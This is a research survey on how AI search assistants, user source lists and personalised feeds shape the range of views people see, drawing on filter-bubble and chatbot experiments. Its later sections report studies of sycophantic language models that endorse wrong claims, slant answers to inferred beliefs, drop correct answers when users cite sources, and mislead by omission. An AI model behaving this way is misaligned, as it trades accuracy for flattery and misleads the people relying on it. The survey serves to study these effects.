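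The table gives the share of claims that at least one page supported and at least one other contradicted. Lower is better, because a claim that acknowledges both sides does not contradict either.

| Model | No instruction about balance | Brief request for balance | Detailed rules for balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

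About half of the claims gave only one side of a dispute in the pages the model had just read, and asking for balance barely changed that. But the measure can be too harsh. If a report attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B, the splitting step may turn this into two one-sided claims, even though the reader saw both views. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why detailed rules requiring models to attribute their information did not do better. The measure also gives every page equal weight, so it penalises a model for following good evidence over a page of nonsense.

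For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 1,000 Americans for their views on tariffs and another 1,000 how AI had changed their lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Eighteen models then summarised the opinions, and a program trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each person, from 0 to 1.

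People who considered themselves in the minority got lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that a program had identified as unusual also scored lower, by 0.03 and 0.04. These gaps are small but larger than chance would produce between groups of unequal size, since randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The scoring program agrees only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48), so the direction of the gaps is more trustworthy than their exact size.

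A summary inevitably leaves out some views, since one page cannot give 1,000 people a sentence each. The problem arises when a summariser treats how often a view appears as a measure of its importance. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that many systems rely on such signals, which can push minority views aside. On the web, frequency is a poor guide even to majority opinion, because many pages may copy one report.

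Readers may not be able to tell from the citations that a view is missing from an answer. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) split AI answers into claims and estimated how well each cited page supported them. In Google's AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22 percentage points lower on this measure than the average for the sources cited alongside them. A forum link can therefore make an answer look broader than its text is. But the forum pages may have been irrelevant or poor, which the measure cannot detect. Short pages also scored low, partly because of how the researchers combined passage scores.

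Reddit Answers draws only on forum posts, but Goyal and colleagues found that it favoured comments that were already prominent in their threads and comments written in formal or directive language. Its answers also used "I" and "me" far less than the comments they drew on. One person's experience can end up presented as general advice, which gives readers less reason to suspect that someone else's experience was different.

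Reading more sources and writing longer answers do not prevent one-sidedness either. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited "deep research" agents, which search extensively before writing a report, and found that 54.7% to 94.8% of their answers to debate questions were one-sided, depending on the agent. Among the ordinary AI search tools in the same audit, Perplexity gave the longest answers and was one-sided on over 83% of debate questions.

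### What a longer list can change

A user's list limits which sources the model can read, and the model may leave some of the views it finds out of its answer. Suppose there are five positions on a question and the model presents at most two, however many it finds. If the listed sites hold only one position, the answer presents one. If the user adds sites until the list covers three positions, the answer presents two, and it still presents two if the list grows to cover all five. Real models are less regular. They may add a position from training that no listed site holds, or present only one of the five.

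The evidence on how much the documents affect the answer is mixed. In Wright's study, retrieval helped most for countries whose topics had the most varied search results (a correlation of 0.73 across 13 groups of topics), which suggests that more varied sources lead to more varied answers. But *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) found that giving a model more varied documents did not necessarily make its repeated answers to an open-ended question more varied.

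The studies' designs may explain the difference. Wright and colleagues matched passages to 200 differently worded prompts and shuffled the most relevant passages, so the model often read different text. Variety between sets of documents may reach the reader more easily than variety within one set.

Results from Reddit Answers fit this explanation. For questions from large communities, when two runs of the same question retrieved identical posts, the answers were nearly identical 90% of the time. When the posts differed, the answers were nearly identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. The answers' overall meaning changed less than their wording, though. Across all pairs of runs, the median similarity in meaning was 0.91, compared with 0.33 for answers to different questions from the same community.

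Adding a sixth or tenth site to a list may do little to widen the range of views in one reader's answer, but source lists could still affect the range of views across the public. If millions of people share a default list, the model may give them all the same position, whereas varied lists would at least produce one-sided answers that don't all take the same side. The model's tendency to settle on one position would therefore make differences between people's lists more important and the length of each list less important.

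This is an inference from experiments on defaults, since none of these researchers gave a model a user's list of preferred sources. Researchers could test it by asking a model the same question with different source lists and counting the claims in each answer as well as the links.

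## What did filter-bubble research find when people chose their own sources?

Researchers were testing whether personalised news narrows what people see long before AI assistants could search the web. Eli Pariser, an activist and internet entrepreneur, named this concern in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He feared that websites would predict what each visitor wanted and so create "a unique universe of information for each of us". A news site that classified a reader as conservative, for example, might show conservative articles more prominently. The reader would then see fewer opposing arguments, perhaps without knowing the site had filtered anything.

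*Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the early evidence and distinguished self-selected personalisation, where people choose their own content, for instance by following accounts they agree with, from pre-selected personalisation, where a website or advertiser chooses for them, often without their knowledge. A source list is self-selected, while a profile that a company infers from someone's clicks is pre-selected. Some features mix the two, as when Google treats a follow in Discover as a preferred source in AI Mode.

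A default source preference is also imposed on the user, but if it treats everyone alike, it creates no bubble in Pariser's sense. A study that compares personalised results with unpersonalised ones will not detect its effect, because the default shapes both. Evidence against filter bubbles is also not evidence against a monoculture, because the two are close to opposites for a whole public. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried that people in "information cocoons" would share too few experiences, whereas in a monoculture people rely too much on the same sources.

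In their review, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues found no empirical evidence to justify strong worries about filter bubbles. People tended to choose news they agreed with, but it was much less certain that they avoided news they disagreed with, and heavy users of partisan outlets also read more mainstream news than average. American survey data linked one-sided news diets to more extreme views, though the effects were small. There was less evidence on pre-selected personalisation because nobody had studied its effects comprehensively. The researchers also warned that problems could arise if the technology improved and personalised content became people's main source of information.

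### Do stated preferences change what people see and read?

*Burst of the Filter Bubble?* (Haim, Graefe and Brosius, 2018) tested how stated and inferred preferences affected the news offered by the German version of Google News. One study varied the preferences a user stated, and the other varied the browsing behaviour from which Google could infer preferences. Stated preferences produced no sign of a filter bubble, and inferred ones had only small effects on the variety of content.

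Google News over-represented some outlets and under-represented others that many people visit. Studies of Google's search and news services in several countries have found a similar pattern, with little personalization and the same few large outlets near the top for everyone. These results look more like the beginnings of a monoculture than the filter bubbles the researchers were looking for.

*No Filter Bubbles?*, an online experiment on news aggregators, found a larger effect. It compared personalised profiles with non-personalised ones and estimated that personalisation changed the diversity of the news by 8% to 12%. But like the German study, it measured what a service offers, and readers can ignore most of that.

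Ivan Dylko, Igor Dolgov and colleagues measured what people read. Their experiment, published in 2017, is the closest of these studies to a test of a source list. They surveyed 600 students at New Mexico State University about politics. A month later, they invited the students to try out a news website in what seemed to be an unrelated study, according to Newswise's *Research shows technology may help speed political polarization*. The 93 students who completed both parts were randomly assigned to one of four versions of the site:

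- a fixed site that nobody could customise
- a site on which students could choose the political leaning of their sources
- a site that had already sorted the articles to match each student's survey answers, without telling them
- a site that had sorted the articles in the same way but let students change the selection

The researchers recorded students' clicks and reading time for five minutes. The University at Buffalo's *Study finds customized content on political websites hurts democracy* (2017) reports that customisation of either kind led students to read more articles they agreed with and fewer that challenged them. The effect was strongest among political moderates. The researchers suspect that committed partisans need a filter less because they know the issues well enough to rebut opposing arguments.

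Automatic sorting reduced the students' exposure to opposing views more than their own choices did. Pacific Standard's *Another Way Facebook and Google May Be Undermining Democracy* reports the researchers' explanation that people like to think of themselves as fair-minded. Deliberately shutting out the other side threatens that self-image, so people may look at an opposing article now and then to protect it. They don't feel this discomfort when software removes the article before they see it.

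In a second paper, *Impact of Customizability Technology on Political Polarization*, Dylko, Dolgov and colleagues (2018) report that letting users change the site weakened the effect of automatic sorting but did not remove it. Dolgov told Newswise that students who could leave their ready-made bubble generally stayed in it, apart from looking at one or two alternative opinions. The paper also links customisation to more polarised attitudes through what people chose to read. This link is less certain than the effect on reading, because the researchers randomly assigned the version of the site but not the articles each student opened.

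The experiment was also very small. If the four groups were equal, each had about 23 students. Comparing two groups that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for media research, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Small studies that do find an effect tend to overstate it. Five minutes on an unfamiliar website is also weak evidence of how people use a list they have kept for a year.

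### People chose more partisan news than Google showed them

*Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on behaviour outside the laboratory. Volunteers in the United States installed a browser extension that saved the search results on their screens during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The researchers could compare the results Google showed, the results people followed, and the news sites they visited by any route.

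The 2022 preprint *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* scored each news site from −1 to 1 according to whether Democrats or Republicans shared its links on Twitter. The table uses the preprint's figures to show the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| News measured | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in the search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
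| Search results followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in all the sites people visited was as large as the gap between Fox News and the more right-wing Breitbart. The gap in search results was less than a third as large in both years. Much of that small gap came from what people typed and from characteristics such as age, so personalisation by Google could explain little of it. The search data for 2020 cover 459 people and 227,659 pages of results, and the browsing data cover 688 people.

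In 2020, about 12% of participants made 90% of the visits to unreliable news sites. The average across all users can therefore be low even when a small group reads a lot of unreliable news.

These results suggest that people's own choices narrowed their news more than Google's ranking did. Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome who commented on the study, said it did not challenge the idea of online echo chambers. An echo chamber in Nguyen's sense depends on distrust of outsiders, which browsing records do not measure. The scores also apply to whole sites, so a visit to a partisan newspaper's football page counts as partisan news.

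The finding also depends on how Google worked at the time. Quartz reported that David Lazer, one of the researchers, said in 2023 that Google could plausibly have prioritized the news sites people already visited, and that this might have made them happier, but that it did not. Google's Favorites now does something similar for users who name the sites themselves. If favourites appear higher in what people see, the gap in the first row of the table could grow closer to those in the rows below.

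### Does a more like-minded feed change people's minds?

Narrower reading matters most if it affects what people believe. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does, in the largest field experiment discussed here. A Facebook feed comes mostly from friends, Pages and groups the user has chosen, in an order set by an algorithm. In 2020, the median American user got 50.4% of their feed from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

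The experiment covered 23,377 consenting users and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, which included the presidential election. Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed for a randomly chosen half of the users.

| Source of posts | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither like-minded nor opposed | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| On the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |

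Politically neutral sources filled more of the space than opposing ones did. People with the altered feed became slightly more likely to click on, like or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw, and slightly less likely to engage with each opposing post. They still preferred agreeable sources, even though the feed showed them less from those sources.

The change had no measurable effect on any of the eight main attitude measures, which included hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. They also tested 272 effects within subgroups, such as people with more extreme views, and found none statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

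Meta, Facebook's owner, helped run the experiment. But the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis, and Meta had agreed that it could not block publication.

The experiment only reduced like-minded content, whereas a source list usually increases it. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test an increase, which they acknowledge might raise polarisation more than a decrease lowers it.

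Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested an increase in the share of recommendations that agreed with the last video watched. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, each participant started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Two of the four took the same side as the last video in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. The rest took the other side. People could watch up to five videos, and the average session lasted 23 minutes.

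Compared with the balanced version, the slanted version made liberals' choices 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' choices 12 points less liberal. Both groups also preferred videos from their own side, choosing them 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by picking at random.

Participants' opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the effects of slanted recommendations were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The exceptions were in one of the two minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, some participants watched videos that grew steadily more extreme, and the researchers again found no substantial effect on attitudes.

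The opening video, which participants had not chosen, had a clearer influence. Moderates who began with a liberal video ended up with different opinions from those who began with a conservative one. In each of the first three experiments, the estimated effects of the opening video were two or three times as large as the smallest effect of the recommendations that the researchers could reliably have detected. The method could therefore detect persuasion, which makes measurement failure a less likely explanation for the small effects of the recommendations.

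### Weak bubbles or short experiments?

These results may mean that filter bubbles are weak. Few people get nearly all their news from one side, and friends, colleagues and television expose them to other views. Political opinions are also hard to change, especially during an election. On this reading, people with partisan opinions seek out partisan news, but the news does little to change their opinions further. That would explain why Robertson found a clear link between people's politics and the news they read, while the two experiments found almost no effect of that news on their politics.

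Alternatively, the experiments may have been too weak or too short. In the Facebook experiment, users with an ordinary feed saw an average of 143 like-minded posts a day, while those with the altered feed saw 92. For the median Facebook user, only about 7% of posts were political. If that share applied to the 51 missing posts, the altered feed removed three or four like-minded political posts a day. Three months of that change may not reverse the effects of ten years on Facebook.

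Whether the length of an experiment matters depends on whether small effects accumulate or fade. Suppose each three months in a filter bubble shifts a person's views by 0.01 standard deviations, which the Facebook experiment was unlikely to detect. If every shift lasts, the total after five years is 0.2 standard deviations, which is noticeable. If half of the accumulated shift fades every three months, the total never exceeds 0.02. A three-month experiment cannot distinguish these cases.

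The Facebook experiment reduced like-minded content for a fairly long period, while the YouTube experiments increased it very briefly. A source list would increase content from favoured sources for months or years, which none of these experiments tested. The results make a large, rapid effect on entrenched political opinions unlikely. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar subjects, on which people have fewer fixed views. Liu, Hu and colleagues note that opinions may be easier to move on issues less prominent than gun control and the minimum wage.

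A 2026 study of X found that its algorithm promotes posts that conflict with users' own values (Petrova, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, 2026), which complicates the idea that algorithms mainly show people what they agree with. The study covered 715 American users, and the effect was stronger among Democrats, according to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* ("X pushes content that provokes anger", 2026). A likely reason is that people reply to posts they dislike, and the algorithm treats the replies as interest. The study concerns what people see, so it doesn't overturn the findings on attitudes. But it does show that choosing sources and reacting to posts can have opposite effects on a feed. People who follow only those they agree with may still see many opposing posts because they reply to them.

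Longer experiments may become easier to run. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, point out that independent researchers can rarely change anything on the big platforms. Open networks such as Bluesky let outsiders run their own recommendation systems with real users, so researchers could test a different feed without the platform owner's cooperation.

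### What carries over to an assistant

In 1995, the technologist Nicholas Negroponte imagined software that would read every newspaper and write each person a summary, "printed in an edition of one". Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues cite this as an early picture of self-selected personalisation. It resembles an AI assistant more than a Facebook feed. Feeds and search results show many items for the reader to choose from, but an assistant does most of the choosing before the reader sees anything, and people rarely click its links.

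The gap that Robertson measured between what people see and what they choose may therefore nearly disappear. Without a source list, this could make people's news less partisan, because a Republican and a Democrat who would have clicked on different results may read much the same paragraph. But if a source list determines which pages the model uses, each of them may get a paragraph based on their own favourites, with no opposing headline beside it. The same list would have less influence on a feed, where other items remain visible.

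Assistants also differ from Facebook in that politics is only a small share of a Facebook feed, where family photographs and other posts dilute its effect. Someone who asks an assistant about a tax proposal gets an answer entirely about that proposal. In this respect, the answer is more like YouTube's opening video, which did influence moderates, than like the list of recommendations that followed. The comparison is loose because many of those videos argued for one side, which an assistant's answer may not do. Experiments with chatbots are a better guide to how much such answers persuade.

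Dylko's explanation about self-image also applies to source lists. A reader who skips an opposing article on a feed knows they have skipped it, but a reader who sets up a source list decides once, and the software repeats that decision on questions they had not thought of. After a few months, they may have forgotten the list and, like Dylko's students whose news was sorted automatically, have little sense of having avoided anything. Dylko and his colleagues suggested requiring people who want filtered news to choose the filter again on every visit. An assistant could do the same by applying a list to one conversation at a time, which is how You.com's thumbs-up works.

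These experiments can also miss effects on a whole public. They compare people whose feeds have changed with people whose feeds have not, at the same time and in the same country, so they can't detect anything that affects both groups equally. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) gives an example. People who post learn from ranking systems which messages spread, and this gradually changes what is available to everyone, including people whose own feeds stay the same.

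An assistant's default source preference is even harder to study by comparing two groups. If most assistants favour the same newspaper, an error it prints can reach people in both groups, and people who never use an assistant can hear it from someone who does. An experiment that gave half of the users a source list could measure how much the list adds to or removes from this shared influence, but not how strong the shared influence is.

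## When does following a user's sources become telling them what they want to hear?

People who name trusted sources are asking an assistant to give those sources more weight. They aren't necessarily asking it to agree with them. An assistant is sycophantic when it sacrifices accuracy to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, in which a model endorses a claim it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Agreeing with a correct claim or respecting a genuine preference isn't sycophantic by this definition.

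### Weighing sources by trust

Suppose a user has no idea whether a claim is true, so their starting belief is 50%. A source they trust at 80%, meaning they expect it to be right four times out of five, says that the claim is true. A source they trust at 60% says that it is false. If the two sources make their mistakes independently, each report multiplies the odds that the claim is true:

odds = 1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 2.67

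Odds of 2.67 to 1 are a probability of about 73%. The table shows what happens if the assistant handles the same reports differently.

| What the assistant does | Resulting belief |
|---|---|
| Weighs both reports by trust | 73% |
| Leaves out the less trusted source | 80% |
| Also counts three copies of the first report as independent | 98% |

Only the first method uses all the evidence correctly. It gives more weight to the source the user trusts more, but the other report still lowers the result by seven points. The last row shows the same mistake Schuster's models made when copied text swayed them.

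The 73% doesn't depend on what the user hopes is true. Two users might agree on how much to trust each source, even though one already believes the claim and the other doubts it. An assistant that weighs evidence by trust gives both of them 73%. A sycophantic assistant could use only accurate sentences and still support 80% for the believer by leaving out the second source, and 40% for the doubter by leaving out the first.

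The trust ratings can also be the problem. If the first source would call the claim true regardless of the facts, its report is not evidence, and confidence in the claim should fall to 40%, based on the second source alone. A user who chose the first source for its views, like Nguyen's Paleo dieter, would then get their own opinion back even if the assistant did the arithmetic correctly.

### People ask chatbots more leading questions

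An answer also depends on the question, and people may ask an assistant more one-sided questions than they would type into a search engine. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) provided early evidence of this. They asked 115 Americans to research and then write a short essay about universal health care, student debt or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Each person used a web search engine, a chatbot, or a chatbot that linked to its references. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents per topic, and GPT-4 wrote the chatbots' answers.

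The researchers measured the share of each person's queries that leaned towards their existing view, minus the share that leaned against it. The average was 1% for web search, 15% for the plain chatbot and 16% for the chatbot with references. People asked the chatbots about 3.5 questions each, so the difference is roughly one extra confirming question for every two people.

People's stated attitudes hardly changed, and their essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. But when the researchers then gave everyone two new articles, one from each side, the chatbot users showed a stronger preference for the one that matched their existing views. Their agreement with the two articles differed by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for the web searchers.

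Sharma and colleagues suggest that a chatbot leads people to talk as they would to another person. Participants' questions were longer and more expressive than search terms. One participant complained about greedy colleges before asking whether debt forgiveness missed the real issue. People also tend to adapt to how their conversation partner talks, which could make them more opinionated when the partner agrees with them.

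Web searchers were also selective after they searched, clicking on an average of 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it. A measure based on queries misses this, so it probably exaggerates how much more selective the chatbot users were.

In a second experiment, another 148 people used a chatbot that either shared or opposed their view. People's queries leaned towards their own side by 43% with a chatbot that agreed with them, compared with 16% with the neutral chatbots and 12% with one that disagreed.

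This experiment resembles a test of source lists because the researchers removed documents that contradicted the chatbot's assigned opinion. But they also told the model to write from that point of view, so the results can't show how much of the effect a one-sided list would have caused by itself.

References made little difference in either experiment, probably because people ignored them, clicking an average of only 0.43 per session. The opposing chatbot made people's essays somewhat more balanced, but it had no clear effect on their questions or on how they rated the new articles. People noticed that it opposed their views, and earlier research suggests that a direct challenge can make people defensive. They did not rate the agreeable chatbot as clearly more biased than the neutral one, so they may have accepted its slant without question.

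There seems to be no direct replication, but later studies are relevant to parts of the result. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which people using ChatGPT visited fewer outside websites than people using Google. Both groups did the search task equally well, so fewer visits need not mean worse answers.

Opposing chatbots have sometimes worked better than Sharma's did. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot before discussing the topic with another person, and an opposing chatbot shifted their opinions more than two other types did. The paper suggests that arguing with an opponent can open people's minds where reading opposing posts may not. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports that Walter reduced ideological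 polarisation over support for Ukraine using GPT-4o instructed to argue for moderate views. The effect was weaker a month later and occurred only in some participants. An assistant can therefore change users' minds by disagreeing with them, but this seems to require that they are willing to argue with it.

### Narrow questions keep beliefs in place

Someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful may search for "caffeine health risks", read about risks and come away with the same belief. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies that tested this pattern with 9,906 participants. People's prior beliefs predicted the slant of their search terms on every topic, though the link was fairly weak (correlations of 0.13 to 0.34). Only 5% to 11% of participants said they were trying to confirm what they believed, and the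 results held when they were excluded. Most people seem to have wanted information but used one-sided search terms to find it.

Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of a search affects beliefs by randomly assigning people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the phrase they had used. When the researchers secretly showed everyone the same results for caffeine, the difference disappeared, so it came from the results, not the phrase. In another study, 52% of students who searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

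ChatGPT's answers to opposite phrases also pushed people's beliefs apart, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. That study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. An assistant that rewrites questions before searching may do better. Microsoft's AI-powered Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but not consistently, and the effect reappeared when the researchers tested Bing on caffeine.

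People did not correct the problem themselves when they searched a second time, and the link between their earlier and later beliefs stayed as strong as before. Asking them in advance to imagine the results of the opposite search cut the gap between the two groups by about half, from 1.7 points to 0.9 on a seven-point scale. Broader results changed people's beliefs more reliably. But people can change their minds fairly easily on most of these topics, and Leung and Urminsky expect smaller effects where political loyalties are involved.

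An assistant can tell users what they want to hear even when their source list is good. Someone who restricts an assistant to PubMed and asks about the health risks of caffeine will get sound papers, but mostly about risks. If the list and the question lean the same way, both make evidence for the other side less likely to appear.

### From a source list to an inferred belief

A list could also change an answer without changing which pages the assistant finds. Suppose a user lists three conservative newspapers and a Catholic news site, then asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. The assistant might infer that the user is a conservative Catholic and emphasise the job losses, even if it finds the same economics papers as it would for anyone else.

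A user's list of preferred sources can lead a model to tell them what they want to hear only if the model sees the list, infers a belief from it, and adjusts its answer to fit that belief. The model sees the list when it is in a saved memory or written instruction, but not necessarily when it is applied as a search filter.

The closest evidence on the last two steps comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary tasks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers had two models guess each student's politics from the conversations. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses somewhat or very accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. A list of political newspapers is probably a stronger clue to someone's politics than two weeks of coursework and cooking questions.

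The students also rated explanations of policy issues that the models had written with and without access to their conversations. Access alone did not make the explanations match the students' politics more closely. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, the match was a quarter to half a point closer, on a four-point scale, than when it had inferred nothing. The sample is small, and the researchers could not randomly assign how accurate a model's inferences were. Minici and colleagues found that the politics of invented readers made no clear difference to the outlets a model chose. The two findings are compatible, because two answers can use the same outlets and emphasise different things.

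Personal information can also make a model more agreeable in general. Jain and colleagues gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Given only the account, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest that the writer had done anything wrong 30% of the time. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what a student's conversations revealed about them, raised this by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no clear change. Some models also became more agreeable after conversations that contained nothing about the user, so part of the effect may have little to do with personal information.

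Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta ran a larger test with 14 models and 3,298 messages. They wrote each message to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular fictional user. When a one-paragraph profile of that user appeared just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

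A short profile may be riskier than the conversations it summarises. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that simply read the earlier chats, and that extracting memories substantially increased the problem. Like an extracted memory, a source list is brief and explicit, and it leaves out the user's reasons. It wouldn't show, for example, that someone reads a conservative newspaper to keep up with arguments they reject.

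Other evidence suggests that the contents of a profile matter less. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), only 5.5% of the sycophancy was specific to a few profiles, meaning that no more than a quarter of the fictional users triggered it on the same question. Most cases occurred with most users. Bhattacharjee's messages were tailored to particular people, which may be why the right profile made such a difference there. If the broader pattern holds for source lists, any list might make an assistant more agreeable, regardless of what is on it. None of these experiments used a source list as the clue to a user's beliefs, so it remains untested whether an assistant would infer beliefs from a list and slant its answers to match.

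Citing a source during a conversation can also pressure a model. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes tests by Fanous and colleagues in which users disputed models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. Models were most likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one when the user cited a source. Those models are old, but the result shows why an assistant needs to check a user's source before relying on it.

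### Where does sycophancy come from?

Companies can make a model sycophantic without intending to. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the update had made it sycophantic.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support, in three large collections of ratings, for the common explanation that models flatter users because people reward flattery when they rate the answers used in training. In the collection with the strongest pattern, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But a model trained on these ratings might still learn to agree when it isn't appropriate.

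Automated judges can also train a model to tell users what they want to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, and the rule for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. For each of 20 values chosen as likely to cause this problem, they trained one copy of a small Llama model on rules that promoted the value and another on rules that promoted its opposite. Inappropriate agreement was 3 points higher on average in the models trained to promote the values than in those trained on the opposites. A company that trains an assistant to respect users' choices of source could make a similar mistake if its grading rules treat agreement as a sign of respect.

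### Do agreeable assistants make people more certain?

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person can become overconfident if an assistant chooses evidence to fit their guess. The person has some initial evidence d₀ and picks a hypothesis in proportion to how probable that evidence makes it. The assistant then supplies an example d₁ that it has chosen to fit the guess, and the person mistakes it for an unbiased sample. For any hypothesis h, averaged over all the guesses and examples that could occur,

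average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The left side is the belief after seeing the example, and the right side is the belief before. People as a group therefore learn nothing about the truth, but each person keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess and grows steadily more certain of it.

The researchers tested this by showing 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asking them to work out the rule, which was that all the numbers are even. A person who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Only 8% of people found the rule when the chatbot picked examples to fit their guesses, and 6% found it with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. Random even numbers, which often contradicted people's guesses, raised the figure to 30%. Confidence rose by 10 points with the confirming chatbot and 5 with the ordinary one, but fell by 57 with random even numbers.

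A number puzzle is very different from a political question, and more people in the random group failed to give a final rating, which might affect the comparison of confidence. But the result matters for source lists because every example followed the true rule. A list could mislead in the same way if it let through only accurate articles that fit the user's view.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics such as gun control, with 3,285 people. According to Iyer, talking to a chatbot instructed to agree made people's attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4 points higher. A disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

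One of these experiments tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A source list that supplies facts from only one side could therefore strengthen someone's opinions even if the assistant never flatters them. People would probably not notice, because Rathje's participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

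Agreement can also change how people treat others. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. People who had one conversation with a sycophantic model about a real conflict were less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. In the 2025 preprint, they also rated themselves about 25% more in the right than people who had talked to a non-sycophantic model. Iyer notes that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which is another way of misleading by omission.

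*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that chatbots can favor users' existing views without driving users further apart. In the experiment, 1,500 people faced decisions drawn from 30 tasks, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and judging public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted the opposite.

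Conlon and Schwardmann think that users allow for the flattery and still learn from the information that comes with it. A chatbot instructed to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, as one would expect if they had learned to discount its praise.

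These results conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng's human experiments compared sycophantic answers with less sycophantic ones, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with no chatbot. An assistant can be worse than a more candid one and still be better than none. *DeliberationBench* (2026) also found no increase in polarisation across 4,088 ordinary conversations. The gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same, although organised discussions among citizens had reduced it.

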